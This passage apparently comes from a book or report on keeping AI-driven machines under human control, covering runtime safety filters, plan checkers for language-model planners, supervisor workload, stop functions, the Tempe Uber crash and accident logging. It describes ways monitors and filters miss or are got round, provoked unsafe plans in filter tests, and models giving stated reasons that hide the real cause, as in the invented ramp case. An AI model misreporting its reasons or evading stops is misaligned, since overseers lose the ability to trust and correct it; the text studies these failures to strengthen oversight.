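The designer sets an outer boundary that the aircraft must never cross and an inner one where recovery begins. The gap between them must be wide enough for the system to notice the problem, switch and recover. If the bridge drone needs 16 metres to do this at top speed, and its corridor extends 50 metres from the approved route, the inner boundary can be no more than 34 metres from the route. If the drone still crosses the outer boundary, the whole system has failed under the standard.

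Let M be the set of situations in which some monitor can detect trouble, and R the set in which some recovery function can deal with it. The standard's protection covers only

M ∩ R

which means the situations that belong to both sets. A drone that can detect a failing motor but has nowhere to land is not covered. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, explain that a designer must either fill such gaps or prohibit flight there. This has a consequence for machines that revise their own plans: a new route can lead out of the covered area, so the software should reject any revision that does.

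Nagarajan and colleagues also describe examples prepared for the standard's appendices. In one, an autopilot learns in flight, backed up by an automatic recovery function and then by a pilot. In another, from the German Aerospace Center, the system ends the flight when a cargo drone crosses a geofence, so that the drone cannot continue over a populated area.

ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. Ben Green's objection to relying on human reviewers applies here too.

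### Choosing the closest permitted action

Switching to a fallback can be abrupt, especially if the fallback is full braking. A safety filter instead changes the planned command as little as it can. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures how much room a machine in state x has left. It is zero or positive in the states that the filter treats as safe and negative in all others. From every safe state, at least one available command must also satisfy

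dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The condition lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it cannot shrink further, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one, provided the model of its motion is correct.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

u = the permitted command that minimises ‖u − u_plan‖²

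If the planned command u_plan is permitted, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the machine receives the nearest command that is.

Suppose the site vehicle has 10 metres free in front of a closed gate. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second squared, after a delay of half a second. From speed v, it needs this many metres to stop:

0.5v + v² / (2 × 2)

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Verdict |
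|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres a second | 2.5 metres | 6.25 metres | 8.75 metres | Allowed |
| 6 metres a second | 3 metres | 9 metres | 12 metres | Not allowed |

The highest speed from which the vehicle could stop in time is about 5.4 metres a second. If the plan calls for 6, a speed-limiting filter would reduce it to 5.4 and let the trip continue.

The barrier function here is the free distance D minus the stopping distance:

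h = D − 0.5v − v²/4

At 5 metres a second, h is 1.25 metres. If the vehicle holds that speed, it uses up 5 metres of free distance every second, so h falls at the same rate. With α set to 4 per second, the condition allows h to fall by at most 4 × 1.25 = 5 metres a second, so the vehicle may hold its speed at this instant but must start to slow immediately afterwards. A smaller α would make it slow down earlier and more gently.

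Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a variant on a modified F-16. Their system blends two commands instead of solving an optimisation problem:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft has plenty of room and rises towards 1 as that room runs out. The backup is a level 180-degree turn. In September 2024 a pilot flew 14 test scenarios and tried to break through an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and a geofence. The aircraft stayed within all three limits.

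The aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the simplified model. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down. The system also began intervening relatively far from the altitude floor. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot more control.

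The flights are impressive but few, and Singletary runs a company that develops such systems. The system was supervising a human pilot, so the tests are only indirect evidence about supervising an AI planner. The mathematics is the same for both, but an AI planner might push against a limit for hours.

### What a physical limit cannot detect

A supervisor sends the site vehicle to the paint shop with drums of solvent. The paint shop's door is shut, so the language model chooses the nearest open building, the staff canteen. The vehicle keeps to a safe speed, gives everyone on the way plenty of room and stops at the canteen door. Its barrier function stays positive throughout, even though the vehicle has taken the solvent to the wrong building.

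A better filter of the same kind would not have helped. The function h depends only on free distance and speed, which can be identical on the way to the paint shop and on the way to the canteen. When they are, any check based on them must give the same result for both trips. The authorised purpose does not appear in any physical measurement either, because it is a fact about what the supervisor decided.

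Du and Chan recommend passing everything a language model produces through a runtime safety filter before the machine acts on it. That would limit the damage a bad plan can do, and the vehicle at the canteen has not hit anyone. But to stop it from taking solvent there, the designer has to include the cargo and the destination in what the software checks, and someone has to supply the rule that solvent goes only to the paint shop. Even then, the vehicle would deliver solvent to a paint shop that had cancelled the order.

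### Filters for model-written plans

Rules about cargo and destinations apply to the steps of a plan, not to motor commands. RoboGuard, the filter whose rules a language model writes, checks these steps. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes how RoboGuard expresses its rules in temporal logic, the notation used earlier for the drone's battery limit. Software can turn a temporal-logic formula into a finite-state machine, a diagram of situations with arrows for the events that lead from one to another.

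For the rule "never enter the canteen with solvent aboard", the diagram needs three situations: no solvent aboard, solvent aboard, and rule broken. The software follows the plan through it:

| Step in the plan | Situation after the step |
|---|---|
| Start | No solvent aboard |
| Load the drums | Solvent aboard |
| Cross the yard | Solvent aboard |
| Enter the canteen | Rule broken |

No arrow leads out of "rule broken", so the plan fails. If the vehicle had unloaded the solvent first, the same final step would have passed. Like Zhu and Wang's system, the filter checks each step by taking earlier steps into account.

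A rule also has to refer to things the machine can recognise. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, explains that RoboGuard ties a rule such as "avoid humans" to particular objects and zones in the robot's current model of its surroundings. If the canteen is missing from the vehicle's map, or is labelled as a store, the rule about solvent has no effect. RoboGuard can also repair an unsafe plan with as few changes as possible, much as a barrier filter adjusts a speed.

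According to the survey, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from over 90% to under 2.5%. The experiments included deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe plans, so 90% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. The reduction is large, but 2.5% is still one case in forty, which is far too many if each could kill someone. Badly written rules are RoboGuard's known weakness, so a site with a dozen stable rules could have a person write them once.

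There is less evidence for other filters. *LogicGuard* (2025) adds a critic based on temporal logic to a language model's planning, but its experiments used only simulated environments, including the video game Minecraft. The paper describes the method as a first step. The survey also covers SAFER, which runs a second language model alongside the planner to add safety checks. This second model can flag dangers that no formula covers, but it can also make the same kinds of mistake as the planner.

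All these filters work only on readable steps, so designers have to rely mostly on physical filters when a vision-language-action model sends motor commands directly. Where a machine has both a readable plan and motor commands, designers can filter both. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with separate monitors for its mission tasks, waypoints, guidance commands and stability.

### False alarms

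People learn to switch off a monitor that intervenes unnecessarily. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering.

In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what pilots would regard as interference. The designers used the results to choose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. Pilots do not consider the system a nuisance if it waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground, but waiting that long leaves little margin for error.

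False alarms can be frequent even when each check is very reliable. A monitor that checks the site vehicle ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports danger, the vehicle will stop for no reason about three times a shift. That may be acceptable on a factory site, where a needless stop takes a few seconds but failing to detect a pedestrian could kill them. Hobbs and colleagues similarly argue that lift doors should reopen too often rather than close on someone.

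### Sensor errors and dangerous fallbacks

If the vehicle's sensor reports 10 metres to the gate when the true distance is 8, the filter still allows 5 metres a second. The vehicle needs 8.75 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the gate at about 1.7 metres a second. A wet surface could have a similar effect. If it reduced the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need 10.8 metres to stop from the same speed. Subtracting 2 metres from every reading would protect against the sensor error, but it would lower the top permitted speed from 5.4 to 4.7 metres a second.

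As with checks on a plan, a second sensor helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate machine-learning components can share faults, and favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Two identical cameras may both miss a glass door that an ultrasonic sensor would detect. Similarly, a monitor that relies on the planner's image software to perceive its surroundings gives little protection when that software is wrong.

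A fallback can also cause harm if it acts on bad data. If a navigation sensor failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore required it to stay inactive whenever a system it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without its protection.

A fallback that works perfectly can still be wrong for the place or moment. Auto GCAS must not pull up during a landing or aerial refueling. The site vehicle's emergency stop is safe in an empty yard but could be fatal on a level crossing, and hard braking might tip over the drums.

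Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent threat first, as a human pilot would, and may therefore cross a geofence while avoiding the ground. Combining the monitors would let the software look for a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, but it takes longer to build and costs more. ASTM requires a priority scheme for systems with several recovery functions, and suggests choosing the function with the lowest risk.

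### Does an automatic monitor count as human control?

One answer is yes, because people made the decisions that the monitor carries out. Under F3269, before the aircraft flies, the designer sets the bounds and the point at which recovery begins. The monitor then applies those decisions faster and more consistently than a person could. The argument that software embodies human decisions is weak for a language model's plan but much stronger for a monitor, because someone wrote and tested its few rules and can explain them. Devitt defends this kind of prior command, and the monitor adds a means of enforcing it.

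The standard also gives little support to the idea that a person's presence is enough. It allows a human to be the complex function, the part that needs supervision. In its ground-collision avoidance example, the pilot is the "unassured function" because even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. When Auto GCAS overrode the student in 2016, it did what the student would have wanted.

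The opposite answer is that a monitor only enforces earlier decisions, while control requires a person to judge the situation as it is. In the vineyard, a perfect monitor would have kept the drone 20 metres from the school but still let it spray during break. Article 36 rejected the view that setting parameters is sufficient for weapons, and stricter enforcement does not answer that objection. The designer who chose the limits may also work for a distant manufacturer, and the operator may not know the limits.

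A monitor can also take control away from people. For part of the F-16 tests, λ was close to 1, so the pilot's commands had almost no effect. The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with this by letting pilots interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. The off switch made pilots trust the system more, but it also lets them remove the protection whenever they want.

The disagreement is partly about which decision is in question. The site vehicle's monitor can fairly count as human control over how fast the vehicle approaches a gate, if the people responsible know and accept the limit. It provides no control over whether solvent should go to the canteen, unless somebody has written a rule about that. An assessor should therefore give a monitor credit only for the limits it enforces, and ask who decides everything else. For decisions that nobody could settle in advance, a person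 must have the ability, time and information to step in while the machine is running.

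## Supervising the machine and stopping it

A runtime monitor lets a vehicle take solvent to the canteen if nobody has written a rule against it, but a supervisor who sees the vehicle turn the wrong way can still stop it. People can therefore catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, but only if they have enough time to act.

### Does the machine wait?

A slow supervisor delays the work if the machine must wait for approval (a human in the loop), but loses the chance to prevent harm if the machine acts unless stopped (a human on the loop). Some designs fall in between and give the supervisor a short time to cancel an action. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested such a design in a simulation of armed drones. The software announced each action before arming or firing a weapon, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto it.

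| Design | What the supervisor can do | What happens if the supervisor is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (in the loop) | Study the step for as long as the machine can safely wait | The machine waits, then uses its fallback |
| Veto | Study the step until the time runs out | The machine acts |
| Watching (on the loop) | Notice a problem and stop it as it develops | The machine carries on |

A veto screen may look much like an approval screen, but it belongs with watching.

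Either kind of supervision can exist in name only. Boardman and McNeish report that diplomats in the UN weapons talks use "nominal human control" for people who are included mainly to satisfy a policy and have little or no real influence. A NATO research group's working description of control requires people to be able to make informed choices "in sufficient time". A supervisor who has two seconds to approve a route is in the loop but doesn't have enough time to make an informed choice.

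### The time budget

An on-the-loop supervisor can prevent a harm only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(stop) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time until the harm happens if nobody acts.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres a second towards a worker kneeling six metres ahead, and its software has mistaken the worker for a box it can push aside. It will hit the worker in four seconds. The times below are invented but plausible.

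| Stage | Supervisor watching the robot | Supervisor reading another screen |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the worker | 0.5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Understanding that the robot will not stop | 0.7 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Deciding to stop it | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Pressing the button and sending the signal | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Braking to a halt | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total | 3 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

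The supervisor who is watching stops the robot with a second to spare, but the distracted one looks up just as it reaches the worker. A better stop button would hardly help, because most of the delay is in noticing the danger. Slowing the robot to 0.5 metres a second near people would help far more, because even the distracted supervisor would then have 12 seconds to prevent the collision.

Suppose a signal takes 20 minutes to travel between Earth and a rover on Mars. An image of a hazard reaches Earth after 20 minutes, the team needs perhaps five minutes to understand it and decide, and the command to stop takes another 20. Perseverance covered 246 metres in two and a half hours on its second AI-planned drive. At that average speed, a rover would travel about 74 metres before the command arrived. It would reach a hazard ten metres ahead in six minutes.

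The rover is therefore too far away for live supervision, but it could still stop at checkpoints and wait for approval. With a checkpoint every ten metres, the 246-metre drive would need 24 stops of 45 minutes each, which would add 18 hours. Mission teams can instead approve a long stretch in advance and leave emergency stops to software on the rover.

### How many machines can one person serve?

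Suppose each of a supervisor's drones needs a 90-second decision every ten minutes. Six drones would take up nine of those minutes, leaving too little time for a seventh. But Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy for more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit leaves seven minutes in every ten for decisions, which is enough for only four drones.

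The requests will not arrive evenly, either. If six drones need a decision at the same moment, the last one waits seven and a half minutes for the supervisor. With four, it waits four and a half. The bridge drone could hover for five and a half minutes before it had to return, so it could wait for the last turn among four drones but not among six.

Researchers call the number of robots one person can effectively operate the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it in a way that comes down to

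FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with it. The fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can supervise, is NT/IT + 1. For the drones, NT is 510 seconds and IT is 90 seconds, so the fan-out is about 6.7.

The formula treats the robots as alike and their tasks as independent. It also assumes that the person turns to each robot as soon as it needs help and loses no time in switching. A designer can raise the score just by slowing the robots, because a slower robot takes longer to need help and so has a longer neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that dealing with each robot takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume that the robots are far from the operator, so their results don't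 automatically apply to a supervisor walking among the machines.

Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a machine waits for attention, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits an average of one minute, the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can supervise) falls from 6.7 to 4.4. In an experiment to measure such waits, 12 people supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Once an operator turned to a drone with a problem, finding and sending a solution took 81.5 seconds on average, so 90 seconds is a realistic figure for a decision. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was finishing with another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that they needed attention.

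Including these delays cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display and the degree of automation. The cut was smallest for the design with the 30-second veto, where software did most of the routine work. Only three people tried each design, so the percentages are uncertain. But well over half of all the waiting time came from people failing to notice a problem, and faster decisions would not reduce that part.

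Newer work also suggests that the simple formula overestimates how many robots one person can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) presents a model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The wider the gap, the fewer robots a person can handle. In a study that compared this model with the two most common older ones, both older models overestimated the number.

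### Watching for something that rarely happens

A person who supervises fewer machines may still miss a failure. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers automate a job partly because people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the process goes wrong. The operator then gets little practice at the skills needed to take over.

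The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth reported in 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can watch for only about half an hour when little happens on the display. In a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, acolyer (2020) applied this to drivers expected to take over a self-driving car in an emergency. Strauch (2017), a retired accident investigator, reviewed the decades of research that followed and concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved.

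The half-hour figure does not hold in every case. Some operators of simulated unmanned vehicles who had little to do kept themselves busier than the task required, and their performance did not necessarily suffer. An employer can also shorten shifts or add a second person. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) proposes relieving people of the "dull and time-consuming task of acting as a failsafe". In one of its designs, the machine handles the routine work and a person takes over when a moral decision arises. That would make the job more interesting, but the person would still have to pay attention if it were up to them to recognise such moments.

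### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

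| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 miles an hour | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
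| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The design relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the system did not alert the driver when the suppression began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

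An attentive driver would not have needed the alert. The car could stop in 2.1 seconds, so a driver who braked within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection would have stopped short of Herzberg. Allowing for the curve in the road, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react, but Vasquez looked up one second before the crash.

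Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Phone records showed that a television show was streaming throughout the trip. But when the system signalled about 19 minutes before the crash that it was disengaging, Vasquez took control three seconds later, so a timely alert could evidently bring the driver's attention back.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for having no effective measures against complacency, and noted that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. The driver, Vasquez, had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second employee from each car.

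Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking as well, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's braking on and put a second employee back in the car. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

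Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, Vasquez admitted endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) dates the hearing to 28 July 2023. The defence said Vasquez had been looking at work messages on another phone, not watching the show. It also argued that once Uber put one person alone in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

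Both sides had a point. Vasquez had enough time to act and an explicit duty to watch the road. But Uber relied on sustained attention, which decades of research had shown to be unreliable, and removed or neglected most of the safeguards that might have made up for a lapse.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Some companies have since removed the driver from the car and now provide human help from an office. In *Advice, Not Control* (2026), Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for about every 43 cars, including any that were parked or charging.

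This does not show that one person can supervise 43 cars. Remote assistants typically help when a car cannot proceed or its software is uncertain, for example at an unusual road closure. The assistant is in the loop for that decision, but nobody has to watch the car between requests. A car going the wrong way may never request help if its software detects no uncertainty.

The ratio is workable only if requests are rare. At 90 seconds per request and a 70% workload, one assistant could serve 43 cars if each needed help no more than about once every hour and a half. Outsiders cannot check whether requests are that rare. Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff intervene, according to his office's critical report on their replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

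Companies also differ in what remote staff may do. Aurora told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its specialists can advise a truck but cannot drive it. Tesla's staff can take control and drive a car at up to ten miles an hour. At Waymo, only a response team based in the United States can move a stopped car, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. Waymo's other assistants, including those in the Philippines, only give advice.

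A delay matters more when someone is steering the car remotely than when they are only advising it. Waymo gave an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, which could be serious if someone is steering it from a desk. A stopped car waiting for advice loses only a quarter of a second. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

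Bad advice can be dangerous even when it arrives without delay. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all seven companies said that their software would ignore unsafe guidance. One incident is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the car's software and its human adviser can fail together.

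### When the plan changes during the job

Field revisions make supervision harder because each one puts the supervisor's picture of the plan further out of date. If a drone revises its plan every five minutes and the supervisor checks it every 20, the supervisor is about four revisions behind just before each check. To intervene, the supervisor must first work out the drone's current plan. If that lengthens a decision from 90 seconds to 150, the 70% limit allows two drones instead of four.

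In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, each operator had one session with seven events that called for replanning and one with 13. In the busier session, drones waited significantly longer in the queue and their problems went unnoticed for longer. The operators replanned the missions themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about machines that write their own revisions.

Software can keep the supervisor up to date through alerts, summaries or forced pauses. Alerts are the fastest, but they interrupt other work, and they have to describe the consequence of a change. The vineyard operator's screen could have shown "School vineyard now at 10:15 instead of 11:30" rather than "Order changed: wind".

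The supervisor can read a summary of changes when they have time. It should compare the current plan with the one a person approved, so that the supervisor can see gradual drift. An ordinary program can list the changed times, places and actions. A summary written by a language model would be easier to read, but might leave out an important change.

Too much help can also distract operators. One of Cummings and Mitchell's displays highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to relieve them. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the sessions. Only three people used that display, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a summary should put what has already changed ahead of advice on what to improve.

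A forced pause turns an on-the-loop decision into an in-the-loop one. It gives the supervisor time to think, provided the machine can wait safely, but it also adds to the supervisor's workload. If four drones each revised their instructions after every five minutes of flying and paused for a 90-second review each time, the supervisor would have six minutes of work for every five minutes of flying, and the drones would soon spend much of their time waiting.

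The machine can list revisions within its mandate in a summary and send an alert for any that bring it closer to people or change when it will be near them. It must pause for revisions that need re-authorisation. The designer could also make it pause after, say, three revisions that the supervisor has not yet read, which would limit how far out of date the supervisor's knowledge of its instructions can become.

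### What a stop function needs

Uber's safety drivers could disengage the software by braking, steering, accelerating, pushing down a red knob or unfastening the seat belt. Each of these actions left the driver to drive the car, which suits someone who is already in the driver's seat watching the road. A supervisor of four robots needs a command that brings a machine to a safe state without further help.

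For a machine that runs on a model's plan, such a stop function has several requirements:

- **Independence from the planner.** The signal goes straight to simple control software or to the brakes, so the model cannot delay it or plan around it.
- **Easy access.** One action is enough, and people next to the machine can use it as well as the supervisor.
- **Authority.** Staff may stop the machine without asking permission, and their employer does not punish them for a false alarm.
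- **A response to lost contact.** The machine does not need a working radio link in order to stop.
- **A lasting effect.** The stop cancels all waiting commands, and the machine stays stopped until a person releases it.
- **Confirmation.** The supervisor's screen shows that the machine has stopped, as measured by its sensors, and not merely that the command went out.

To deal with lost contact, the supervisor's station can send the warehouse robot a signal every half second, and the robot can stop if three in a row fail to arrive. At 1.5 metres a second, it would travel 2.25 metres before it reacted and another 0.75 metres while braking, so the designer has to allow for three metres of movement after the link fails. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but cause more needless stops where reception is weak.

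A stop must also cover any instructions the robot has already sent to other machines, such as a lift or a second robot, because those instructions stay in force when only its wheels stop. Before releasing the robot, the supervisor should see the current plan and either approve it again or replace it.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping a machine can be dangerous indoors as well as in the air or on a level crossing. A care robot that loses power while lifting a patient may drop them. If it freezes instead, it may keep someone pinned against a wall. A delivery robot that stops in a fire exit is usually harmless, but during a fire it can block people's escape.

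Sudden braking is also a risk in traffic, because a stop that protects a pedestrian in front can endanger the people behind. Of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not give the reasons, so it is unclear whether hard braking contributed.

Many machines need one command that brings them to a safe place or position, such as the roadside or a landing site, and another that halts them at once. The time budget has to include the whole manoeuvre. If a car needs 15 seconds to pull over, then t(stop) is 15 seconds, even if its brakes could halt it in three.

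Driverless cars often pull over by themselves when they lose contact with their remote assistants. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without guidance, but it may need guidance because it cannot work out what to do. Developers should test this fallback in the situations that usually prompt requests for help, such as roadworks, as well as on clear roads.

Allowing a machine to delay a stop is also dangerous, because a planner that can decide when to stop could keep delaying. The exceptions should be few, and people should write them in advance. For the level crossing, a rule could be: "If any part of the vehicle is on the crossing, drive forward until it is clear, then stop." Simple, tested control software should apply that rule without any input from the language model.

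## Keeping records and assigning responsibility

A supervisor who stops a machine in time to prevent an accident may still not know why the machine was about to cause one. If the supervisor stops it too late, the people harmed will also want to know who was at fault and who should pay. The answers depend on records made at the time, because the model may have written the final plan seconds before the accident, and its developer may have replaced the model since.

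### What to record

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs at least:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings
- the person's request and everything else the model received, such as maps, sensor readings and camera images
- the original plan, before anyone changed it
- each human edit, and who made it
- each check and its result, including any check that the software skipped
- who approved the plan, when, and what their screen showed
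- every field revision, the event that triggered it and the model version that wrote it
- every intervention by a person or a runtime monitor, and what the machine did next

A log can easily omit what the operator saw on the screen. If the vineyard drone's log had recorded only "operator notified", the operator would have seemed to know more than they could have learned from the notice, which read "Order changed: wind". Ordinary software, not the model, should write the log. The clocks used for its timestamps must also agree. If the stop button's clock runs two seconds slow, the log may show a person acting before the event they were reacting to.

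### A cabinet on a ramp

In an invented case from March 2027, a storage company in Germany uses a new robot to move its customers' furniture.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Supervisor's request: "Cabinet from unit 12 to the loading dock by 14:20. Keep it upright." |
| 14:02:25 | Planning model 4.2 writes the plan: corridor B, lift, loading dock |
| 14:03:05 | Supervisor closes the front hall to the robot because customers are waiting there |
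| 14:03:08 | Checks: plan is within limits ("upright" means a tilt below 10 degrees) and passes simulation |
| 14:03:20 | Supervisor approves the plan |
| 14:05:00 | Developer's automatic update replaces model 4.2 with 4.3 |
| 14:11:40 | Trigger: lift does not respond |
| 14:11:49 | Model 4.3 revises the plan: ramp instead of lift. Reason given: "The ramp is the safest remaining route." |
| 14:11:50 | Checks: revision is within limits; no simulation |
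| 14:11:51 | Supervisor's screen shows "Route changed: lift unavailable" |
| 14:13:04 | Supervisor sees the robot going down the ramp and presses stop |
| 14:13:05 | Robot brakes; cabinet falls and crushes a label printer |

The stop itself tipped the cabinet over. The cabinet is 40 centimetres deep, and its centre of gravity is in the middle, 1 metre up. On a level floor, it starts to tip if the robot slows by more than

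9.81 × 0.2 / 1 ≈ 1.96 metres per second squared

where 9.81 is the acceleration due to gravity and 0.2 is half the depth in metres. The robot brakes at 1.5, so the same stop in corridor B would have done no harm. The ramp drops 1 metre in every 8, a tilt of about 7 degrees, which is within the limit and would not topple the cabinet by itself. But gravity is already pulling the cabinet forwards there, so braking at just over 0.7 is enough to tip it.

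| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the planning model | Version 4.3 tries harder to meet deadlines | The timing of the update; a warning to customers |
| Integrator, which built and sold the complete robot | The 10-degree limit ignores braking | The limit; the rule that lets an approval survive an update; the lack of a simulation for revisions |
| Operator, the storage company | The manual recommends level routes for tall loads | The robot's map, by closing the ramp; the supervisor's training |
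| Approver, the supervisor | The cabinet was tall; the front hall was full | The plan at 14:03; the robot's movement after 14:11 |

The integrator was best placed to prevent the accident because it knew about the flaw in the limit and could have corrected it on every robot it sold. The supervisor had 73 seconds between the notice and the stop, but the notice did not mention the ramp. Calvert describes a model for automated cars that formalizes this kind of comparison by scoring how much meaningful control each person involved can exert.

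### Why a model's stated reason may not be the cause

A model's explanation, like its plan, is only a likely continuation of the text so far. After choosing the ramp, a model could naturally call it "the safest remaining route" whether or not safety affected the choice.

A model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions with the options arranged so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to answer A to new questions too, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

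An investigator can test a stated reason by running the model again on the saved inputs and changing one thing at a time. Suppose 100 runs of each kind at the storage company gave these results, with the model waiting for the lift in all the other runs:

| Model version | Deadline in the request | Runs that chose the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 14:20 | 81 |
| 4.3 | None | 9 |
| 4.2 | 14:20 | 14 |

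Version 4.3's stated reason for choosing the ramp was safety, but it rarely chose the ramp when the test removed the deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced the choice. The old version rarely chose the ramp even with the deadline, so the update mattered too. The test shows only what the model tends to do. Version 4.3 sometimes chose the ramp without a deadline, so the deadline may not have caused its choice that afternoon. The test can't be run if the developer has withdrawn version 4.3, so a company that rents a model should secure the right to rerun old versions after an accident.

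### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator only if that person could foresee and control what it did. A machine that learns while it works comes to follow rules that nobody wrote or can fully predict. According to Matthias, society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will sometimes fail.

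Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and its commander did not choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

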